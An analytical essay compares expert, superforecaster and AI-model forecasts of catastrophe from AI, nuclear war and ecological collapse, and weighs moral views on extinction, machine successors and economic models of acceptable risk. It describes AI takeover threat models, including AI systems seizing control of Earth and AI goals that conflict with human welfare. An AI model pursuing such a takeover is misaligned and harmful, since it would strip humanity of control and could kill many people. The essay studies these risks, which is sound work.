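The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* and cover any incident involving nuclear weapons, including terrorism. The last column is the extinction forecast divided by the catastrophe forecast.

| Danger and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
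|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The last column is a rough estimate of e in the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Based on the superforecasters' answers, e is nearly ten times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons.

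These shares are rough because the person with the median catastrophe forecast may not be the person with the median extinction forecast. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.9%, 0.01% and 0.1% respectively. The medians are 2% and 0.1%, which gives a share of 5%. But their individual shares are 90%, 0.5% and 1%, so the median share is 1%.

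The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural disasters such as asteroids add up to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. They may have been allowing for dangers that nobody had asked about, or the gap may exist only because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all causes.

The teams' written arguments help explain why the shares differ so much. People who doubted that AI could kill everyone pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to peoples who avoid contact with the outside world. Either group alone could keep the human population above 5,000, the tournament's threshold for extinction. Others replied that an AI might kill such people as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding.

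Forecasters disagreed about how to use the historical record on nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons have never killed a tenth of humanity, so many took zero as their starting point. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Some used a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If something has not happened in n years, one can be 95% confident that its yearly chance is below 3/n. For 77 years, the limit is about 3.9% a year. That rate would make a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 about 95% likely, so the rule excludes very little. One team noted that the choice of starting point could change the final estimate by a factor of ten or more.

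Forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter. Some thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a worldwide war would. A few distrusted the research because many nuclear winter researchers have campaigned for arms control. Nuclear experts gave twice the superforecasters' probability of catastrophe but more than seven times their probability of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the chance of war. But there were only 13 nuclear experts, so a few unusual answers could have moved their median a long way.

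### No forecast for ecological collapse

The tournament had no matching question about ecological collapse. Participants forecast climate technology and other environmental trends, but not the chance that a warming climate or failing ecosystems would kill a tenth of humanity. When the institute announced the results, one reader asked where man-made climate change would rank and said he would have expected it to come first, but the tournament had not collected the forecasts needed to rank it.

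The question closest to ecological collapse was whether world production of the main crops would fall by at least 70% within three years at some point before 2100. Both groups put the chance at about 6%. According to Williams, most teams thought nuclear war was the most likely cause, and several cited the famine study by Xia and her colleagues. Some forecasters thought climate change could also cause such a fall, but they disagreed about its effects. The 6% therefore cannot be used as an estimate for ecological collapse.

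Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change cannot be compared directly with the tournament's 0.074% for nuclear weapons, because Ord was estimating existential catastrophe over a century, while the superforecasters were estimating extinction by 2100. Ord also gave nuclear war the same estimate as climate change, so he did not rank either risk above the other. A forecast of direct deaths would also leave out the indirect effects that most worry Kemp.

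### Where the forecasters would spend money

Before and after the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion among the dangers. For the $50 billion, they had to imagine a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes.

Both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and put AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI deserved less money than nuclear weapons overall but was more underfunded at the time, so the next dollar would do more good if it went to AI.

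AI experts and superforecasters agreed more about funding than about probabilities. The experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, yet both groups wanted to put more money into preventing it. But funding preferences do not measure danger alone. Someone might think AI and nuclear war were equally likely to kill everyone and still prefer to fund AI safety, because few people worked on it or because another researcher could make more difference there.

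### Four months of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. If participants had carefully weighed each new piece of evidence, their views should have moved closer together. Karger and colleagues think it more likely that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially on questions about a future so distant that they would never be embarrassed by a wrong answer.

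They give two findings in support. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first finding has innocent explanations. For example, someone who expects dangerous AI in 2040 has no reason to make unusual predictions for 2024.

The less worried forecasters also did better on reciprocal scoring. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another's answers. Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together,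 so their higher scores may not reflect greater skill at forecasting extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate to work out exactly where they disagreed. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. No two groups in the tournament were nearly as far apart on nuclear war.

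### What had come true by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. On average, superforecasters had given that result and the actual outcomes on three standard tests of AI models a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

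Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. If forecasters have also been too optimistic about how quickly cheap technology will replace fossil fuels, they may be underestimating future warming, though two technologies are weak evidence for that.

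Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, which is a good reason to use medians despite their faults.

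Participants' short-range accuracy had no detectable connection with their beliefs about long-range risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than the rest. So nobody can settle the argument by pointing to the better forecasters, at least until more questions resolve in 2030.

The errors about AI still matter, because a forecaster who expected AGI to arrive late, or never, would naturally put a low probability on its killing everyone by 2100. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters again underestimated the pace of AI progress, this time over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

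A survey after the tournament indicates roughly how large this effect is. The superforecasters who answered it gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070, they gave 1% for 2100 and 3% for 2200. Under the same assumption, AI experts raised their estimate for 2100 from 2% to 6% and gave 7% for 2200. Correcting the superforecasters' views about timing would therefore raise their estimate for 2100 more than fourfold but still leave it below the experts'. The remaining gap comes from disagreement about what AGI would do once it existed, and no test of AI's progress so far gives direct evidence about that.

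### The panel of 2026

The newest large set of human forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median forecasts for a catastrophe that AI directly causes.

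| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute calculated the share of the total risk that each person attributed to AI, and the median was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Without assuming either rate of progress, the experts' medians were 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 10% for one from any cause.

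These figures suggest that experts expect rapid progress to add danger from AI without changing the other dangers much. With rapid progress, AI accounts for 10% out of a total of 15%, which leaves 5% for everything else. With slow progress, AI's 2% is about 30% of the total, so the total is near 7%, which again leaves about 5%. This is rough arithmetic with medians, and it could hide large effects that cancel out. For example, AI might make vaccines better and nuclear crises worse.

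The panel did not forecast extinction. The tournament's medians imply that between 18% and 25% of AI catastrophes would kill everyone. At that rate, a 10% chance of catastrophe would mean roughly a 2% chance of extinction. The wave also does not separate nuclear war from ecological collapse, so the 5% for everything else covers both, along with pandemics.

Forecasters argued that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about how severe a disaster would become. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause such an accident by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

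The forecasters also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Those who gave AI a large share of the total risk thought it was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share treated nuclear war, disease and other threats as serious dangers in their own right. Some of the difference between 67% and a lower figure therefore comes from how they count a nuclear war that AI helps to start.

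The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which Henry Willis and his colleagues at RAND produced for the American government in 2024, covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. It found the risk from AI especially uncertain because much of the danger lies in making other hazards worse, and because the outcome depends on how fast the technology improves, where people use it and how well they govern it. Geologists can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth by counting craters, but nobody has a comparable record for AI. The assessment did not conclude that the risk from AI was small. This uncertainty justifies a wide range of estimates, and the top of the range may matter more to a government than the middle.

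The LEAP experts are similarly uncertain. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Some of the forecasts have already proved too cautious about timing. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or greatly help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and this happened in 2026.

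### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the median of four leading models' answers. The median chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, it was 19%. AI would account for about 65% of that total, close to its share in the human experts' forecasts for a scenario of rapid progress.

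The models' estimates differ considerably. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. One reason to take the answers seriously is that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test in July 2026. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI has shown skill on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers still need to learn how that skill declines on other kinds. A question about an unprecedented catastrophe in 2100 is far from traditional. The models have also learned from human writing, which includes a great deal of argument about AI risk, so their agreement with the experts is not independent evidence.

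### Warnings of a takeover within three years

Some people who work on AI give much higher figures. Paul Christiano, who invented the method of training AI models from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, lectured in Toronto in November 2026. According to Wells (2026), he began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Constantin (2026) reports that he puts the risk at about 10% for the coming year. The EconoTimes (2026) gives his three-year figure as near 50%, assuming that AI companies take no proactive steps to prevent a takeover.

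Christiano was forecasting an AI takeover, not extinction. He meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth and that any person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. The claim in the subtitle of Wells's article, that AI will probably kill "most of us", is stronger.

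The difference in definition explains only part of the gap between Christiano and the LEAP experts. If only one takeover in ten killed a tenth of humanity, his 10% chance of a takeover in the coming year would mean a 1% chance of a global catastrophe in that year alone. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% for the whole period to the end of 2030. Christiano must therefore expect either much faster AI progress or much less success in controlling it than they do.

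He does expect very fast progress. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Combined with his 10%, this suggests he would expect such a system to take over a little less than a third of the time, at least in the first year. A sceptic could accept that estimate of the chance of takeover and still reach a far lower figure by expecting superintelligence to take decades.

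Christiano knows the technology well, and recent experience is a reason to listen to insiders about how fast it will advance. Their record on AI progress is less clearly a reason to trust their judgment on whether a takeover would succeed or how many people would die. His forecast has one great advantage over the tournament's, because everyone will know within three years whether a takeover has happened. If none has, that will count against his 50% estimate only if companies also did nothing to prevent one.

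### Percentages, odds and definitions

Forecasts of very small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public alongside the tournament, people's estimates of extinction were six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. A drop of that size would turn 2% into 1 in 50 million.

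The likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first numbers that come to mind. People usually see percentages between 1 and 99, and they see long odds mostly in lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may therefore write "1%" on one form and "1 in 10 million" on another. The examples of low probabilities that the institute included with the odds question might also have lowered the answers.

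Nobody has shown that the wording affects experts as strongly as it affects the public. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect on experts, because they had already thought about the subject, and on superforecasters, because they are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still matter enormously. He is right about the absolute figures, since an expert's estimate of 3% would become 0.3% if answering in odds cut it only tenfold.

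Anchoring might also distort comparisons between dangers. If people are reluctant to give probabilities much below 1%, they will exaggerate the smallest risks most, and their estimates for different dangers will be closer together than their actual beliefs. This would make the probability of extinction by nuclear war look too close to that of extinction by AI. But 1% was not a hard limit for the superforecasters, whose median estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million.

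Definitions can change a forecast just as much. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* describes a survey in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them each more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Those odds are much higher than LEAP's 0.3% by 2030, but the survey defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilization. A million deaths is far fewer than a tenth of humanity, which is 800 million people, and a $100 billion loss could occur without anyone dying.

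Even careful organisations mix up extinction with other bad outcomes. The institute says Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 25% chance of human extinction in the next few decades. But he actually said, at an Axios event in September 2025, that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean extinction, a dictatorship or a disaster with many survivors. Hadshar's collection of estimates for AI also mixes figures for extinction with figures for any existential catastrophe. Its estimates run from 0.0005% to Ord's 10% and include Carlsmith's 5%.

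### Who chose to answer

The tournament's experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many have long regarded AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The tournament also required months of unpredictable work, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that humanity might soon end.

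Superforecasters have the opposite weakness, a tendency to expect too little change. They earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, when little usually changes. This tendency led them to underestimate AI progress, and it would not help them forecast an event that can happen only once.

These biases affect the size of the forecasts more clearly than the comparison between risks. People who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high probabilities for nuclear weapons and disease, so part of the disagreement is about how dangerous the world is in general. Dividing one risk by another removes some of that difference. Superforecasters thought extinction from AI was 5.1 times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Dividing the AI experts' 3% by the nuclear experts' 0.55% gives a similar ratio of 5.5, although the experts' probabilities were about eight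 times as high as the superforecasters'.

Ord put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. Hadshar writes that Ord and the tournament's superforecasters agreed on the ratios between risks, but their ratios for AI and nuclear war differed by a factor of about 20. This is mainly because the superforecasters were much less worried about AI, since their figure for nuclear weapons is close to Ord's. The experts' ratio is harder to interpret because AI specialists estimated one risk and nuclear specialists estimated the other. If both groups exaggerate the danger they study, the errors would partly cancel, making the ratio look more reliable than it is.

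## How the outcomes are ranked

Ranking the three routes requires moral judgments as well as probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but less likely to kill everyone. Which of the two is worse therefore depends on how much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors. Two other moral questions also affect the ranking: whether it matters what replaces humanity, and how much people lose if they survive under an AI's control.

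### The last one per cent

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranks these in that order, from best to worst. Parfit expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater.

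Counting deaths gives the opposite answer. With eight billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone else adds only 80 million. But those 80 million could have had descendants. Even if the population never grew and each person lived 80 years, a million people would be born every year, or a trillion over a million years. Parfit pointed out the Earth should stay habitable far longer than that.

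His argument assumes that the survivors' descendants would last. If a war that killed 99% of people had a 50% chance of leading to extinction within a few centuries, it would eliminate half of humanity's expected future, so a war that killed everyone would be worse by a smaller margin.

Most people do not share Parfit's judgement, at least at first. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about versions of his comparison. In one version, described by the British Psychological Society, a catastrophe killed either 80% or 100% of the world's population. Fewer than a quarter of those asked thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%.

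More people found extinction uniquely bad when it happened to an animal species, when it involved less direct harm, or when the researchers told them to consider the long-term consequences. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. This explains why people often don't find human extinction uniquely bad, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because someone can think about the future at length and still decide that the living matter more.

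### People who would never exist

Some philosophers reject Parfit's conclusion because nobody suffers by not being born. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, distinguishes three views on adding people who would live happily and make nobody else worse off. Antinatalists think the world is better without these people, while pronatalists think it is worse. Jeff McMahan, a pronatalist, calls extinction the worst of all practically possible outcomes. Roberts thinks that, with some restrictions, the world is neither better nor worse without the additional people.

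A thought experiment by Jonathan Glover separates the loss of future people from the deaths of existing ones. Everyone alive can take a pill that makes their life as good as possible but leaves them infertile. In Roberts's version, each existing person has a welfare of 10 with the pill and 8 without it, but without it there will also be a great many future people, each with a welfare of 10. Everyone who exists is better off with the pill, so anyone who thinks taking it makes things worse must be counting the loss to people who will never exist.

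McMahan argues that the happiness a child would have should count in favour of creating it. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to create a child whose life would be miserable, because of what the life would be like for that child, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to a happy child. Roberts replies that the miserable child exists in the world where it suffers, while the happy child never exists in the world where it misses out. She thinks a loss counts against a world only if the person who bears it exists there at some time.

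Her reply makes neutrality consistent, but such views struggle with choices that affect who is born. Suppose a government chooses a cheap energy policy that will kill many people in 200 years. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so its victims would never have existed under the safer policy. If their lives are still worth living, the cheap policy is worse for no one. Parfit said in a talk on the problem that any principle that approves the policy for that reason must be false. Roberts thinks these difficulties often come from how philosophers have worded the idea, and she words her own condition more loosely.

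Someone who is neutral about the unborn can still care about extinction. If a war or an AI killed eight billion people, each of them would lose the rest of their life, and Roberts counts those losses in full. On her view, though, killing the last 80 million people would be bad mainly because of their deaths, rather than because of the loss of future generations.

The choice between these views can change the relative value of two options by a factor of more than a million. In *debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*, a dialogue that argues both sides, one voice compares preventing 10,000 untimely deaths with reducing the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. If everyone who might ever live counts, the reduction in risk helps about 100 million people and is 10,000 times better than preventing the deaths. If only the eight billion people alive now count, it saves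 an average of 80 lives and is 125 times worse.

### Where AI overtakes nuclear war

A simple score shows the effect on the ranking. Every catastrophe with survivors is assigned a badness of 1, and extinction a badness of W. A danger's score is the percentage chance that it causes a catastrophe with survivors, plus W times the percentage chance that it causes extinction.

The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. That leaves 3.926% for lesser catastrophes, so nuclear weapons score 3.926 + 0.074W. Their figures for AI were 2.13% and 0.38%, so AI scores 1.75 + 0.38W. The two scores are equal when W is 2.176 / 0.306, or about 7.1.

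| How many times as bad extinction is (W) | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 7.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 11.3 | 39.8 |
| 1,000 | 77.9 | 381.8 |

Someone who agrees with Parfit would choose a W in the hundreds or more, which would make AI clearly the worse risk. Someone who counts only deaths could rank either danger first, depending on how many people a typical lesser catastrophe kills. If it kills 10% of humanity, extinction kills ten times as many, so W is 10 and AI comes first. If a typical lesser catastrophe kills half of humanity, W is 2 and nuclear weapons come first. The ranking changes at about 14%, and a nuclear war that caused the worst famine in the models would kill a far larger share than that.

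The score counts all lesser catastrophes as equally bad, whatever their cause, and leaves out what happens to the survivors after 2100. Leaving out the survivors' fate could matter a great deal. If one in 20 lesser catastrophes of either kind eventually led to extinction, the total chance of extinction would rise from 0.074% to 0.27% for nuclear weapons, and from 0.38% to 0.47% for AI. Even for someone who cared only about extinction, AI would then be less than twice as bad as nuclear weapons, instead of about five times as bad.

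With the specialists' forecasts, AI scores higher than nuclear war whatever the value of W. The AI experts' figures give a score of 9 + 3W, and the nuclear experts' figures give 7.45 + 0.55W. However, each group estimated only the danger it studied.

Ecological collapse is not in the table because the tournament did not collect the forecasts needed to rank it. If it were likely to kill a tenth of humanity within five years but very unlikely to kill everyone, its rank would depend on W in the same way that the rank of nuclear weapons does.

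### Living nature or machines

Two disasters that killed every human could leave very different worlds. Many animals and plants would probably survive a nuclear war or an ecological collapse, and intelligent life might evolve again. After a takeover by a runaway AGI, machines might run the Earth and leave little room for nature.

Another intelligent species would have plenty of time to evolve. The dinosaurs died out about 66 million years ago, and a billion habitable years would contain 15 periods of that length. But animals existed for more than half a billion years before any of them built a civilization, so intelligence like ours may be rare even where animals thrive. People who value wild animals or ecosystems for their own sake would see value in a living Earth even if no new civilization ever appeared. Someone who thinks most wild animals suffer more than they flourish might disagree.

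The case for valuing AI successors rests on the idea that a life's value depends on what it is like to live it, whatever the body is made of. On this view, if machines could feel pleasure, love one another and understand the universe, it would be arbitrary to dismiss their lives because they ran on chips. The roboticist Hans Moravec presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring in *Mind Children* (1988). The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), arguing that if people could create successors with much better lives than their own, they might have a duty to let those successors replace them. Tegmark's "descendants" scenario describes a gentle version of such a replacement.

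Successors would be worthless in this sense if they felt nothing. Bostrom has described a future of great wealth and advanced technology in which no conscious being is there to enjoy it. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), the philosopher Shannon Vallor finds nothing in the structure of language models that could support experiences. A system can talk fluently about pain without being able to feel it. Her argument concerns today's models, and a successor might work differently, but great intelligence alone would not prove that it was conscious.

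The worst possibility is that AI successors suffer. An AI might create vast numbers of conscious workers and care about their output but not how they feel. A world like that could be worse than an empty one, even though it would be full of intelligent life.

Machine successors would also raise the stakes because they might leave the Earth, whereas a nuclear war that ended humanity would do no harm beyond it. They would need no air or food and could survive journeys of thousands of years, so they could settle other planetary systems and copy themselves there. If their lives were good, this could create far more value than humanity ever had. If they felt nothing, they might use up places where other living beings could have flourished, and if they suffered, the suffering would spread with them.

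A hypothetical example shows how close in value the two outcomes can be. If a good human future is worth 1 and an empty world 0, a living Earth with a 20% chance of producing an equally good civilization is worth 0.2 on average. Suppose AI successors have a 30% chance of being worth 1 and a 15% chance of suffering enough to be worth −1. Otherwise they feel nothing and are worth 0. Their average value is 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15, slightly less than the living Earth's. Reducing the chance of suffering from 15% to 5% would reverse the order, and nobody can estimate these chances to within ten percentage points. If the successors spread to a thousand planets, their good and bad outcomes would both be a thousand times larger and would far outweigh the living Earth.

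None of this makes killing people acceptable. The victims of a takeover would lose their lives whether or not their killers were conscious, and many people also care specifically about human families, languages and traditions. Uncertainty about successors is also a reason to keep humanity going, because people could study machine consciousness for centuries before deciding whether to create successors. A runaway AGI would take that decision away from them.

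### Survival without control

During the Cold War, some people said they would rather be "red than dead", meaning that communist rule would be better than dying in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) thought this comparison was too narrow to settle whether nuclear deterrence was right, because it left out people in other countries and, perhaps most importantly, the effects of a nuclear war on future generations.

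Counting future generations also matters when comparing extinction with permanent disempowerment by an AI. For people alive at the time, survival would be better unless their lives became terrible. Future generations would strengthen the case for survival if their lives were good, because there could be so many of them, but if an AI kept people in misery, they would make survival worse, perhaps worse than extinction. Human tyrants eventually die and their governments fall, but an AI might stay in power for as long as its machines worked.

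Permanent disempowerment and extinction both count as existential catastrophes, but that does not make them equally bad. Some losses of control are also worse than others. Humans have lost control in both Tegmark's "protector god" and "zookeeper" scenarios, but most people would presumably much rather live under the kindly protector god.

People benefit from belonging to a species that can overthrow bad rulers and correct its mistakes, even though most people today have almost no influence over the direction of civilization and many live well without it. Under an AI that nobody could resist, they would depend entirely on its goals staying favorable to them.

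Survivors of a nuclear war might be cold and hungry but free to rebuild, while people under a benevolent AI might be healthy and rich but never free again. The AI's subjects could be much better off for thousands of years, even though humanity could keep more of its long-term potential after the war. A ranking by lost potential may therefore rate a comfortable loss of control as worse than a war that kills billions, which is a strong reason to doubt that potential is all that matters.

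Disempowerment that looked permanent might also end, because an AI could break down, change its goals or hand power back. Humanity could not recover from extinction, so survival without control seems the better outcome unless the AI's rule is likely to cause lasting and severe suffering.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Economists instead ask what risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) begins with a simple rule. Let g be the yearly growth in consumption that AI brings, δ the yearly risk that it kills everyone, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Continuing to use the AI is worthwhile as long as δ × v is smaller than g.

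American regulators' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, while yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the expected loss is worth 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gain, so people should continue with AI. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss rises to 12% and they should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

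As people become richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption, so at some point they should stop using the AI. That point depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its appeal. Under one common assumption, logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction however rich people already are. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, they should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. Many economists instead assume that satisfaction has an upper limit. In one such case, people should stop after four and a half years, by which time they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

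Jones also calculated the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting for different benefits. In the table, a higher number in the left column means that extra wealth loses value faster, and 1.01 is nearly equivalent to logarithmic utility. "Longer lives" means a life expectancy of 200 years instead of 100.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and longer lives |
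|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If there is a limit to how much satisfaction people can get from wealth, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years of life do not lose value the way a second house or a tenth car does. The argument therefore depends far more on how much AI improves medicine than on its effect on income.

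Jones's calculation treats the certain death of 10% of people and a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. This corresponds to a W of 10 in the nuclear and AI scores when a lesser catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse than this weighting implies, and that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

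In his model, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as future people are given more weight, unless lives also get longer. In that case it can rise above 90%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives too. This is a strange conclusion for someone worried about extinction, and it comes from adding up the welfare of enormous numbers of possible people, the same step that makes the lost future so large in Parfit's argument.

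### The economics of p(doom)

People who work on AI often call their estimate of the chance that it ends in disaster their p(doom). Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break this number into four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that people create AI able to do every economically valuable task better than humans. If they do, p₂ is the chance that it takes over the important decisions. If it takes over, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing. Finally, p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at first cannot correct them when something changes. Together they give

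p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Two people with a similar p(doom) can expect very different futures. If all four probabilities are 50%, doom has about a 19% chance (12.5% through bad goals at the start and 6.25% later). Growiec and Prettner call extreme abundance under an AI that stays well aligned "cornucopia", and it has only about a 6% chance. If instead the AI is certain to arrive and has an 80% chance of taking over, and p₃ and p₄ are each 10%, then doom has a 15% chance and cornucopia a 65% chance.

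Growiec and Prettner describe five ways an AI takeover could go wrong.

- The AI does not care about people and uses everything for some other purpose, such as making paperclips.
- Its idea of human welfare leaves out something essential, such as oxygen or fresh water.
- Its idea of human welfare includes something deadly, such as a blissful but lethal drug.
- Fast growth causes side effects that it fails to prevent, including pollution, climate change, nuclear war and the loss of human purpose.
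- The AI stops working after people have come to depend on it completely.

In this scheme, nuclear war and ecological damage are possible consequences of rule by AI, so they would add to the probability of AI doom. They would be separate entries in a list sorted by final cause.

Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk a benevolent planner would accept. In their main example, AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, welfare counts for 3% less with each year of delay, and satisfaction from wealth has an upper limit. The planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would use the AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

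The 196-year figure depends heavily on the 3% discount rate. At that rate, welfare two centuries from now counts for about 1/400 as much as welfare today, so almost all of the future that Parfit worried about barely affects the result. Without a discount, no temporary boom could make up for certain extinction.

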